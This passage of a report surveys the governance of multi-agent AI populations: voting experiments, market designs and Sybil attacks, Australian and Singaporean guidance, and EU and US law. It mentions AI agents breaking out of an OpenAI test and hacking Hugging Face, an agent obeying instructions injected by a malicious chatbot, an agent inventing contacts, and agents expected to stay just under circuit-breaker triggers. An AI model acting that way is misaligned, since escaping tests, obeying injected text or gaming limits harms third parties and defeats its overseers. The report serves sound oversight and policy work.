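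Rehm then tried three changes in the harshest setting. Letting the models reason for longer raised successes from 1 to 11 of 40 groups, and all 11 successful groups had expelled members. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote produced only 6 successes. A shared fund of 100 units also produced 11 successes, and 10 of those groups kept all five members. At the final capacity, the lake falls 7 units short of the group's needs each round, so the fund could cover the gap for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts. The other 29 groups still failed, because the agents also had to limit their fishing and pass a law to share out the money.

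The form of the ballot mattered as much as the law. Rehm tested one expulsion law with different start dates. Voters approved it 8 per cent of the time when the preview named an agent that would leave at once, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen only in a later round. Telling voters who would later have to leave reduced approval of the delayed version to 33 per cent. Two-thirds of those who saw the delayed law mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so failing to notice it does not fully explain the higher approval.

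A preview of a law's immediate effects can therefore miss its most important effects. A hostile agent could exploit this by writing a law that looks harmless at first but does damage once some condition is met. Because these laws are programs, an operator could run each one against several possible futures before the vote.

Instructions also changed how often agents accepted their own expulsion. In the harshest setting, they did so 34 per cent of the time without a note, 91 per cent with a note about their duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent with a note about self-interest. In a population with many owners, each owner could choose its agent's note. Selfish agents would then tend to stay while dutiful ones accepted expulsion, so the owners who wrote the least cooperative instructions would benefit from the vote.

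These are small groups with one kind of resource, and each ballot experiment used a single law. The results show that details of a voting system can determine what agents approve, but the percentages may not hold for other groups.

### Markets for agents

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed using markets to govern much larger populations. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies agent economies in two ways. An economy is intentional if someone designs it and emergent if it grows out of many separate decisions to use agents. It is permeable if it and the human economy can affect each other, and impermeable if it is sealed off. The same distinctions apply to other populations. For example, Vaid's networks were intentional and sealed, while the July message board emerged in an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal.

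Tomašev and colleagues expect an emergent and highly permeable agent economy unless someone acts to prevent it. They cite as a warning the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. A company can seal its own market but cannot alone control how open the whole agent economy is. A completely sealed economy would be useless, because an agent economy's value comes from affecting the world outside it.

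They suggest sharing scarce resources through auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same number of credits. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of fairness is that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Users could spend more on what they care about, such as data or the computing power needed for speed.

Suppose ten agents want only computing power and bid all their credits. Each gets 10 per cent. Now suppose one of them registers as five agents, and the market gives every registered identity the same credits. There are now 14 identities, and the agent controls five of them, so it gets 5/14, or about 36 per cent. The other nine fall to 1/14 each, or about 7 per cent. In general, if one of n agents uses k identities, its share is

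k / (n − 1 + k).

With 88 identities, the average number of agents per owner in Moltbook's early database, it would get 88/97, or about 91 per cent.

Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) explains that the classical theory of such markets treats every identity as a separate participant and guarantees fairness between identities, an approach that fails when identities are very easy to create. In the example, all 14 identities have the same amount of compute, so none has reason to envy another, and the unfairness shows only when compute is totalled by owner.

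The simplest remedy is to give credits to each verified owner rather than each agent, which requires the identity checks described in the previous section. The agent's five identities would then split a single 10 per cent share. For individuals, Tomašev and colleagues suggest proof that an account belongs to a unique human, based on trusted contacts or an iris scan. This suits personal assistants better than company-owned agents, because a company can have legitimate reasons to own thousands of agents and can also set up subsidiaries to claim extra credits.

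Another option is to charge a fee for each identity. A second identity raises the agent's share of the compute from 10 to about 18 per cent, so to deter this the fee would have to be worth about 8 per cent of all the compute. If every agent had to pay it, an honest one would lose most of the value of its 10 per cent.

Equal credits may not produce equal results even when everybody is honest. In *Project Deal* (2026), a real market run by Anthropic, 69 Anthropic employees each received a $100 budget and let Claude agents trade their belongings. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. In two parallel versions of the market, Anthropic randomly gave each person either Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. Across all versions, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

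People rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so an operator relying on complaints would have missed the difference. The agents were haggling, and an auction of identical units of compute would leave less room for skill. However, Tomašev and colleagues accept that more capable agents may still bid better or get more out of what they buy.

### Reputation, deposits and limits on contagion

A market can also reward good conduct by publishing agents' records, but agents can use false identities to corrupt these records too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of an agent that uses three identities to praise a fourth. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues therefore call for reputation systems that resist such attacks, and for deposits that an agent loses if an independent AI overseer finds it malicious or negligent.

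A deposit deters an agent that cares about money if

p × D > G,

where D is the deposit, p the chance that the overseer catches the agent, and G what it would gain by cheating. If cheating earns $1,000 and the overseer catches one cheat in five, the deposit must be more than $5,000. Splitting into five identities brings no advantage here, because each identity needs its own deposit. But honest agents with little money could not afford to take part.

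The same paper proposes several ways to keep trouble from spreading. The market would separate agents from the open internet and the financial system, and would check whatever passed between them. Circuit breakers would automatically slow or stop trading after events such as a sudden jump in transactions. The main argument for automating this is speed. If a fault starts with one agent and the number affected doubles every minute, an automatic halt after five minutes would limit it to 32 agents, but a human who took 15 minutes to step in would find more than 32,000 affected.

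Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to learn the limits and stay just below them, so they want to keep the exact triggers secret. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published their rules and penalties. A market could combine the two approaches by publishing the penalties and hiding the levels that trigger an inspection, as tax authorities do. Owners would still need a way to challenge a halt without learning how to evade the next one.

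They also want four layers of defence: the market's rules, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. If each layer missed 10 per cent of problems and their failures were independent, together they would miss only 0.01 per cent (0.1⁴ = 0.0001). But the failures may not be independent, because an AI overseer that runs on the same model as the traders may miss the same problems. Someone also has to run these layers, and whoever captured that central position could switch off the protections or use them against competitors.

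None of this describes a working market. *Distributional AGI Safety* describes many of its measures as not yet fully developed in practice. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends supervised pilots, such as managing a university's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles, but does not report running any.

### Better performance and good ends

Törnberg distinguishes a group's capability (what it can achieve) from its alignment (whether it keeps to purposes and limits people have set). Better institutions can improve capability without improving alignment. The July agents, for example, used their division of labour and their rules to break into another company.

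Much of the evidence on institutions concerns capability. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents learn useful roles through bidding and rewards. Removing parts of the market, such as the auction, generally reduced performance. This is a proper comparison with and without an institution, but better performance does not show that the agents were safer. Research City's 30 per cent saving is also a measure of capability, and cheaper training would help anyone who wants a more powerful model for any purpose. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured a harm directly in their simulated markets, so their results are more informative about alignment.

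Törnberg offers seven principles, drawn mainly from research on human institutions. Members should contribute in return for what they use. Authority should be accountable and open to challenge, and different functions should be separate. Members should judge independently and have reasons to criticise and correct one another. People should set the group's purposes and revise rules that fail.

These principles can conflict with practical safeguards. For example, Törnberg wants independent appeals against editors' decisions, while Asaria and colleagues fear that letting applicants answer their reviewers would open a channel for collusion. An appeal to a separate panel might satisfy both if the applicant never communicates with the original judges. Törnberg also argues that human authority must be accountable to the people it affects, but Research City has no equivalent check on its mayor.

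*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) uses a theory by the sociologist Talcott Parsons to divide the work of a functioning society into 64 parts. It finds at most 12 of them (19 per cent) in the software and services around OpenClaw, including Moltbook, though its sensitivity range runs as high as 30 per cent. The list may be a useful checklist, but it doesn't show that filling any particular gap would have prevented the breach or the spam.

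### Experiments, proposals and the right to leave

The works differ greatly in how much anyone has tried out.

| Work | What people ran | Comparison without the institution | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Simulated markets with two firms | Yes, 90 runs per version | Governing agents in real use |
| Asaria and colleagues | One research city | No | Tests against a planner and a swarm |
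| Rehm | Fisheries with five agents | Yes, 40 runs per condition | Larger groups and other voting rules |
| Anthropic | An office market for 69 people, in four versions | No; it varied the model instead | – |
| Tomašev and colleagues, both papers | Nothing | – | Auctions, reputation, deposits and circuit breakers |
| Törnberg | MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers, with no results reported | No | Matched populations under different rules |

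Törnberg, who designed and runs MoltJournal, proposes the experiment that would fill most of the gaps. Researchers would give matched populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources, change only the rules, and measure capability and alignment separately. As with the simulated towns, they would need several populations under each set of rules.

Of the five functions, these institutions mainly provide incentives, though their ledgers and logs make monitoring easier. But a single organisation ran each experiment, and its agents could not leave, whereas agents with different owners could. The agent that gets 36 per cent of the compute by using five identities would get only 10 per cent in a market that counts owners rather than identities, so its owner would prefer a market with weaker rules.

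The nine honest owners prefer the stricter market because it raises their shares from 7 to 10 per cent. If they can tell the two markets apart and are free to move, they may leave the cheat with nobody to exploit. A strict market is also more likely to keep its members if it controls something they can't easily get elsewhere, such as a large pool of compute. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) lists such questions as open research, including which institutions survive hostile participants and which attract the populations that adopt them.

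## Official guidance in Australia and Singapore

A company that lets its agents deal with outsiders has to work out which failures it can fix itself and which depend on someone else. Australia and Singapore have both published non-binding guidance on this. Australia's is *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (10 August 2026), which the research organisation Gradient Institute wrote for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Singapore's is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. The Australian document shows more clearly who can act on a failure, while Singapore's gives a single company more practical advice.

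### Three tiers

Gradient Institute sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent, such as when an insurer's own agents process its claims.

In the second, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, as sellers do on an online marketplace. An agreement binds the organisations, and shared infrastructure, such as message formats and monitoring, constrains their agents. Gradient Institute compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow the same international rules.

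In the third tier, agents interact with unfamiliar agents in an open environment with no central authority. A company can either limit its agent to a few narrow tasks or adopt voluntary standards that let agents check one another. The infrastructure for the second option is still largely immature.

A company's tier depends on where it deploys its agents, not on how capable they are, and it can change without the company noticing. For example, a shop might test its customer service agent only with people. If a customer then sends an agent instead, the shop's agent is dealing with one the shop doesn't govern, and the customer's agent might not identify itself as an agent.

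OpenAI's agents also changed tiers in July. They began in the first tier, but when they broke into Hugging Face, they were acting outside any rules the two companies shared.

Most companies that Gradient Institute consulted were still in the first tier or close to it. In mid-2026 they rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, except in coding tools that split work among helper agents. Agents that dealt with customers had narrow jobs, and often only one was active at a time. Much of the guidance on the other two tiers therefore covers deployments that few companies have tried.

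### One wrong number in three settings

The same error becomes harder to fix in each tier. Suppose a supermarket chain has 500 crates of milk, but its stock agent reports 50. A purchasing agent, which aims to keep 500 in stock, orders another 450.

If the chain owns every agent involved, Gradient Institute calls this a cascading reliability failure, in which one agent accepts another's error as valid input and the consequences grow. This is more likely when the agents exchange free text, which leaves room for plausible but wrong statements, when they share a model and therefore its blind spots, and when no agent checks the final result against the original task. Gradient Institute cites a study by Barrak of a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed first plan was the best predictor of failure and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

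One remedy is a structured handoff, in which agents fill in a fixed form instead of writing freely. A form would catch a missing number, but it would accept either 50 or 500. The chain needs a rule that compares the count with yesterday's, or a second model that looks for implausible figures, to catch the milk error.

The second model should differ from the first, but that may not be enough. Gradient Institute cites Kim and colleagues, who found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. A check that only compares two models' answers would miss those cases. The agents in the AI Village ran on models from several companies, yet they still treated o3's invented contact list as real.

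If the order goes to a dairy through a marketplace, the dairy's agent receives a valid order and the chain's purchasing agent has a record of low stock, so neither sees a mistake. The handoff can also add another mistake. If a crate means 12 bottles to the chain and 20 to the dairy, the chain expects 5,400 bottles and the dairy sends 9,000, even though both agents filled in the form correctly. The marketplace could prevent this by defining "crate" for everyone and making both agents restate the terms before a deal becomes final. It could also add a waiting period in which either company may cancel. Without one, the chain cannot undo the order alone, and the milk may spoil before anyone settles the dispute.

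In an open environment, the wrong figure might reach a public data feed that agents use to predict shortages. Agents at unrelated shops would then buy milk early, and other agents would treat those purchases as further evidence of a shortage. Each shop would see only its own slightly unusual order.

| | One organisation | Several organisations with shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
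| Who can detect the error? | The chain, which holds every log | Each company in its own logs; the marketplace across companies, if members must share data | Each company on its own side; nobody sees the whole pattern |
| Who can stop it? | The chain, by pausing its agents | Each company for its own agents; the marketplace, by pausing trade | Each company for its own agents; the feed's operator can correct the figure but cannot stop the buyers |
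| Who can repair the damage? | The chain, by restoring its agents to an earlier state and correcting the order | Both companies, through cancellation or a dispute process | Each company for its own records; no common process exists |

The middle column describes what good rules would allow. Members of a marketplace that didn't require them to share data and couldn't pause trade would be little better off than outside it.

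### Four practices under stress

Gradient Institute examines four governance practices that become harder when agents interact. The first is attribution, which can fail in three ways. The records may be incomplete, or complete but too complicated to show which step mattered. The harm may also have come from many actions that were each reasonable, with no decisive step. Better logs help with the first two problems. For the third, organisations can decide in advance which person or role will be accountable for the result.

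Authorisation means ensuring that an agent acts with its principal's permission. It fails when an agent without permission to do something asks an agent with permission to do it, and the second agent assumes the request is legitimate. It can also fail when permissions change during a task. In one of Gradient Institute's examples, a buyer authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on computer hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000 partway through a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Checking permission again before each important action would prevent this.

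People overseeing agents need to understand what the agents are doing in time to intervene. If 100 agents each request six approvals an hour, and one person can properly review 30 an hour, a company needs 20 reviewers working at all times. Gradient Institute recommends setting a maximum workload for reviewers and slowing the agents down when requests exceed it. Automatic rules can handle harmless, reversible actions, which leaves reviewers more time for serious ones.

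Evaluation becomes less informative from one tier to the next. A company can test its own agents together, but it may not be able to inspect its trading partners' agents. In an open environment, it doesn't know which agents its own will encounter, and an unfamiliar agent may behave well in a test and badly afterwards. One example of dangerous behaviour is enough to prove that an agent is capable of it, but clean tests can't rule it out, however many are run.

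These practices overlap with identifying, evaluating and monitoring. Gradient Institute also covers incident reporting and incentives, but as possible remedies rather than as separate practices.

### Problems that nobody owns

Each tier ends with problems that a deploying organisation cannot solve alone.

| Tier | Open problem | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Evaluation | Standard methods for testing whole systems over time |
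| | Risk approval | A way to approve an agent when nobody can list everything it might do |
| | Readable reasoning | Cooperation among developers to avoid training it away |
| | Incident data | A place to share the minor failures that companies find internally |
| Shared rules | Incompatible standards | A clear home for the work of connecting different vendors' systems |
| | Joint testing | Long-running test environments that several organisations can enter |
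| Open environment | Identity | A widely trusted issuer of agent credentials |
| | Reputation | A system that resists fake identities and a bias towards praise |
| | Emergency stops | A way to halt agents and reverse changes across platforms |
| | Concentrated power | Somewhere to observe a few agents gaining too much capability or influence |
| | Readable messages | Agreement on what people must still be able to understand |

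Some of these problems have an obvious first step, such as no longer rewarding models for unreadable reasoning, although a developer that does this alone may lose ground to competitors. Emergency stops are harder because no existing organisation can halt activity on every platform. A marketplace can halt its own trade, but other platforms can carry on. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, no standards body has brought the operators together to plan a joint response, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business.

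There is a similar gap in monitoring an open population. A marketplace can compare its members' behaviour because they interact through it, but nobody is in that position in an open population. Companies could voluntarily pool their data, although the methods are at an early stage.

The obstacle to establishing agents' identity is mostly institutional, because the technical standards are mature. Gradient Institute proposes Let's Encrypt, which issues free, automated certificates for secure websites, as a model for agents. It suggests that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to organise an equivalent, but none has done so.

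That suggestion is about the closest Gradient Institute comes to advising governments. Its report is an analytical framework and makes no policy recommendations. The risks it covers were selected based on current evidence and are not meant to be exhaustive. It leaves companies to choose their own controls because the right choice depends on what is at stake. The Australian government states that publishing the report does not commit it to any course of action.

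Gradient Institute does not analyse dealings between two consumers' agents, so it probably excludes much of what happens on Moltbook. It also excludes failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, so the three tiers show who could respond when agents go wrong but are less helpful when the principal is at fault.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's minister for digital development and information, Josephine Teo, launched the first version of the country's framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide in the world for companies that want to deploy agents responsibly. Version 1.5, released on 20 May and updated on 5 June, draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and adds a discussion of risks from multi-agent systems.

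Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

IMDA asks deployers to do four things. First, they should decide whether a task suits an agent and limit the tools and data the agent can reach. IMDA prefers hard limits to instructions, so deployers should block a forbidden tool rather than tell the agent not to use it. Second, they should name people to be responsible for the agent and approve its most serious or irreversible actions. Third, they should test agents, introduce them gradually and keep monitoring them. Fourth, they should explain to users what an agent can do, and train staff so they can still do essential work if the agent fails.

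Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, shows how the first two might work. It scored each type of internal IT request by how much damage a mistake could cause, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent now handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve, and it doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

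IMDA warns that agents in groups may multiply uncontrollably, misunderstand each other, collude or pursue conflicting goals. For example, a customer service agent might offer refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks them to protect revenue. Developers can reduce some of these risks by making agents communicate in fixed formats and limiting the memory they share. IMDA says researchers are still studying how far multi-agent risks differ in kind from single-agent risks. It also recognises that testing becomes harder when agents cross organisational boundaries, but does not set out how the organisations could test them jointly.

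### Testing, monitoring and responsibility

The two documents agree on many points, but they are not independent. IMDA cites an earlier Gradient Institute report on multi-agent risks and thanks the institute for its contribution. Gradient Institute in turn recommends Singapore's framework to its readers.

Singapore's IMDA and Australia's Gradient Institute both want companies to test agents together as well as separately. IMDA advises repeating tests in realistic conditions and checking what happens to the other agents when an attacker compromises one. Gradient Institute suggests starting with a few agents in a sandbox, then adding more and deliberately causing faults, such as late replies and contradictory results.

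The main difference concerns other companies' agents. Gradient Institute proposes that shared rules require joint tests. If joint tests are impossible, a company can build stand-ins for its partners' agents, although the results depend on how well it guesses their design. For example, the supermarket could test its purchasing agent against an imitation of the dairy's, but if it gave both agents its own definition of a crate, it would miss the difference in crate sizes.

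IMDA gives more detailed advice on monitoring within a single company. It recommends keeping logs that nobody can delete, setting alerts for unusual behaviour and automatically refusing an action when no human is available to approve it. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule agents, since a low rate may mean the reviewers approve everything without looking.

That figure is hard to interpret alone. If reviewers overrule 1 per cent of requests, the agents may be wrong 1 per cent of the time, with reviewers catching every mistake, or wrong 5 per cent of the time, with reviewers catching only a fifth. Gradient Institute proposes planting known errors among the requests to measure what share the reviewers catch. In the first case they should catch nearly all, and in the second only about one in five. A company could easily use both measures.

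For a population with several owners, Gradient Institute also proposes that participants share incident reports and that common infrastructure be used to look for patterns across companies, such as sellers raising prices together.

IMDA's guidance on responsibility mainly covers the supply chain behind one company's agents. IMDA tells deployers to use contracts to divide duties such as security and data protection with their suppliers. If a supplier reveals too little about its agent, IMDA says the deployer should restrict the agent's access or reconsider using it. This advice is useful, but Gradient Institute would place most of these relationships in the first tier, because it counts a company and its AI supplier as jointly deploying one agent.

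Neither the supermarket nor the dairy supplies the other's agent, so both can follow IMDA's advice on suppliers without settling who pays for the extra milk. Gradient Institute suggests that companies agree in advance on a dispute process and on how to share liability. It does not say how they should divide the loss, and leaves it to legal scholars and regulators to determine whether existing law already does so.

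### Who uses the guidance?

The Australian report illustrates its tiers with real deployments, including Telstra's trial of agents that repair its telephone network and Pactum's agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers. These examples show that the tiers fit existing products, but not that the companies use the framework. Evidence of uptake could hardly be expected when the report first appeared.

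Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework offers more evidence because it includes case studies from named organisations. Bank of Singapore, part of the OCBC group, uses agents to draft reports on the origin of customers' wealth, but people make the final decisions. PwC Singapore has three agents that draft sections of internal reports, and it divides responsibility for them among the project owner, a risk team, the developers and the users.

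Whether the framework caused these practices is less clear. GovTech, the government's technology agency, began introducing coding agents in October 2025, three months before the framework's launch. It started with its own staff and lower-risk systems, and did not let the agents connect to outside tools through MCP. IMDA says it collected existing good practice, so the organisations probably had some influence on the framework. IMDA also chose which case studies to publish, and they do not compare similar organisations with and without the framework.

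Several of the companies restrict their agents' contact with outsiders. The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, by default confines agents built into other firms' software to that software. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 agents across its business with broad access to internal information. When it built an agent to talk to outsiders, it gave that agent a separate, selected set of data and had staff check every incoming message before it reached the agent. Checking every message may be sensible for one agent, but it would be slow and expensive for a large population.

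Tests that Google ran with Singapore's government come closest to covering an encounter between agents with different owners. One agent had to check the safety of other organisations' chatbots, so the testers considered what would happen if a malicious chatbot put harmful instructions in its replies. In some instances the agent followed the instructions and visited whatever web address it received. The testers suggested restricting the agent to approved websites, which its operator could do without help from the chatbot's owner.

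## Law in the European Union and the United States

When one agent causes harm, the law can usually hold the company that built, sold or ran it responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents cause harm together, because each company may have acted reasonably and the damage may come only from the combination of the agents' actions. Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law that makes anyone responsible for what a group of agents does. The EU regulates AI models and certain risky uses of AI, while American proposals focus on the most powerful models. Both leave most other harm to ordinary liability law.

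### An outage with three causes

Suppose 2,000 shops take card payments through an app from firm A, which sends the payments over firm B's network to firm C's servers. Each firm has built an agent on a model from a different AI laboratory. Firm A's agent resends payments that fail, firm B's moves traffic away from slow servers, and firm C's switches off idle servers to save electricity.

One afternoon a server slows down. Firm B's agent moves its traffic to a second server. Firm C's agent switches off the first, which now looks idle. Firm A's agent then resends thousands of delayed payments, and the second server fails. The shops can't take cards for six hours and lose $3 million in sales, although no agent broke its owner's rules.

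If all three agents were necessary for the outage, each firm caused it in the ordinary legal sense, because it would not have happened without that firm's agent. But if any two of the agents would have been enough, each firm could truthfully say that the shops would have lost the same money without its agent. Courts can address this by asking whether each agent was a substantial factor in the harm. They would still have to decide the harder question of whether any of the firms had been careless.

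### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 assigns duties by role. A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system "under its authority". The three laboratories are therefore model providers, while firms A, B and C are both providers and deployers of their agents.

| Role | Main duties | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it; for the most powerful models, also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
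| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, build in logging and human oversight, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign human oversight, keep logs for at least six months and tell the provider about serious incidents | The same dates as for the provider |

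The high-risk duties should originally have started in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them.

Article 72 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and where relevant this monitoring "shall include an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". This is close to what supporters of population-level testing want, but it applies only to high-risk systems. It also requires a provider to analyse the effects on its own product, and gives it no right to see another company's logs.

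Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code lists colluding with other AI systems and "mis-coordination or conflict" with them among the tendencies that may make a model risky. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, who both work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, credit the Code with being the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of interaction between agents. A laboratory that signs the Code has to consider these tendencies when it looks for systemic risks, but it does not have to test its agents alongside a competitor's.

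A stronger complaint, in an essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, is that no framework requires or enables laboratories to evaluate what happens when their agents interact. This is fair about requirements, apart from the Code's modest list, but less fair about what laboratories can do, since several of the experiments described earlier used competing companies' models, which anyone can rent. However, a laboratory can't easily obtain a rival's unreleased model or a customer's actual set-up, with its permissions, tools and memory. SIPRI proposes neutral sandboxes for models from different providers, coordinated by a UN telecommunications agency, the network of national AI safety institutes or an industry body. The Cooperative AI Foundation paid for this essay too, so the two pieces don't independently support the claim that new governance is needed.

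Technical standards should eventually turn the Act's broad phrases into specific tests. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC gave this work to a joint committee, JTC 21, which is well behind schedule. The Commission wanted the standards for high-risk systems in 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October of that year. The delay was one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz expected JTC 21 to produce standards that would replace the Code by 2027, which looks ambitious.

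The Act would probably do little about the card outage. It treats AI that manages critical infrastructure as high-risk only if the AI is a safety component, and an agent that resends payments or saves electricity probably isn't one. Article 72 would then not apply to any of the three firms. Even if it did, the outage would probably not count as a serious incident, because the Act's definition covers "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure and this outage was over in six hours.

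The Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law that isn't about AI, would do more. Since January 2025 it has required financial companies to report major technology failures to their regulator, with a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of them. If firm A is a licensed payment company and the outage is large enough, the firm must report it whether or not agents were involved. The law also allows financial companies that share a supplier to take part in pooled security tests. This is a useful precedent for joint testing of agents, because it addresses the problem that no customer can run a realistic test of a shared supplier alone.

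### The White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal law, but companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

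Oddly, these deadlines put the auditors in place a month before the standards. The auditors may use that month to learn how each company works, but until the standards are ready they will have to choose their own criteria or accept the company's.

An outside auditor who regularly reviewed OpenAI's security alerts might have asked in June why the test was still running. But a company that hires an auditor voluntarily could set terms that put some questions off limits, as OpenAI did with Wijk and colleagues.

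The accord would matter very little for the card outage. Firms A, B and C have not signed it, and the announced deadlines concern the signatories' internal controls. An auditor at one of the three laboratories could find those controls excellent and still learn nothing about the loop between the agents.

### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026), would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 5 December.

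| Proposal | What it would evaluate | Who could halt a model | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Developers' management of catastrophic risk, through licensed independent organisations | The Secretary of Commerce, in the July version | Revised version announced |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Advanced models before release, through independent organisations | The federal government, by refusing approval | Announced on 3 December |
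| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Models before internal or external use, through government evaluators inside the companies | The Secretary of Commerce | Discussion draft, released on 2 December |

Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills, so the details below could easily change, and they have already changed a good deal. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) dates the original FRONTIER Act to 23 July. That version had a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte. According to Hashim and colleagues, he is not formally on the revised version, and SAFE AI is now the only one of the three bills with support from both parties.

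The federal proposals' treatment of state law has changed too. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered. In September, Stan described a Senate draft that would also have overridden state AI laws (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. This matters because the binding rules for now are state laws such as California's SB 53, which has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026.

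#### FRONTIER

The July text of the FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to fit group failures into a law about models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. The largest developers must let an independent organisation assess them continuously. If that organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional suspension order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million a day.

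The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill whose text the U.S. House of Representatives published, sets two conditions for a catastrophic risk. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The card outage meets neither condition. Even an outage that cost $5 billion would not meet the second, because the three agents attacked nobody and obeyed their owners.

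The definition also excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute". This sensibly protects a laboratory whose model happened to be running when something else failed, but the bill's definitions set no threshold for a material contribution. If three models each contribute a third of a disaster, their developers could all argue that the combination was to blame. A court would probably reject that argument if each model was necessary for the disaster, but the argument would be much stronger if 300 models each made a tiny contribution.

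The text deals better with incidents like the one in July. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, points out that three of the four kinds require no harm. One of these three is loss of control of a model, which seems to describe agents that break out of a test. The post gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours. OpenAI would have met it if the 72 hours began when the company connected its agents to the attack, but not if they began when responders first saw those agents moving through the network in June.

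#### MONITOR and SAFE AI

The MONITOR Act would work as a licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This approach has a weakness for populations, because an examiner can test a model against sample agents, but the agents it will meet and the memories it will accumulate do not exist yet. The July incident also happened before any release, with a research model in a company's own test.

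SAFE AI would cover that case, since government evaluators would test models before developers use them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre at NIST, could also require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. The sponsors evidently had the events of July in mind. In a release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs complains that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, but the emergency power to halt models would come almost at once.

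Liability is the most relevant part for the three firms. Hashim and colleagues report that SAFE AI would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would be fairly simple to apply to the July incident, since Hugging Face was the third party, OpenAI was the developer, and nobody had intended the attack.

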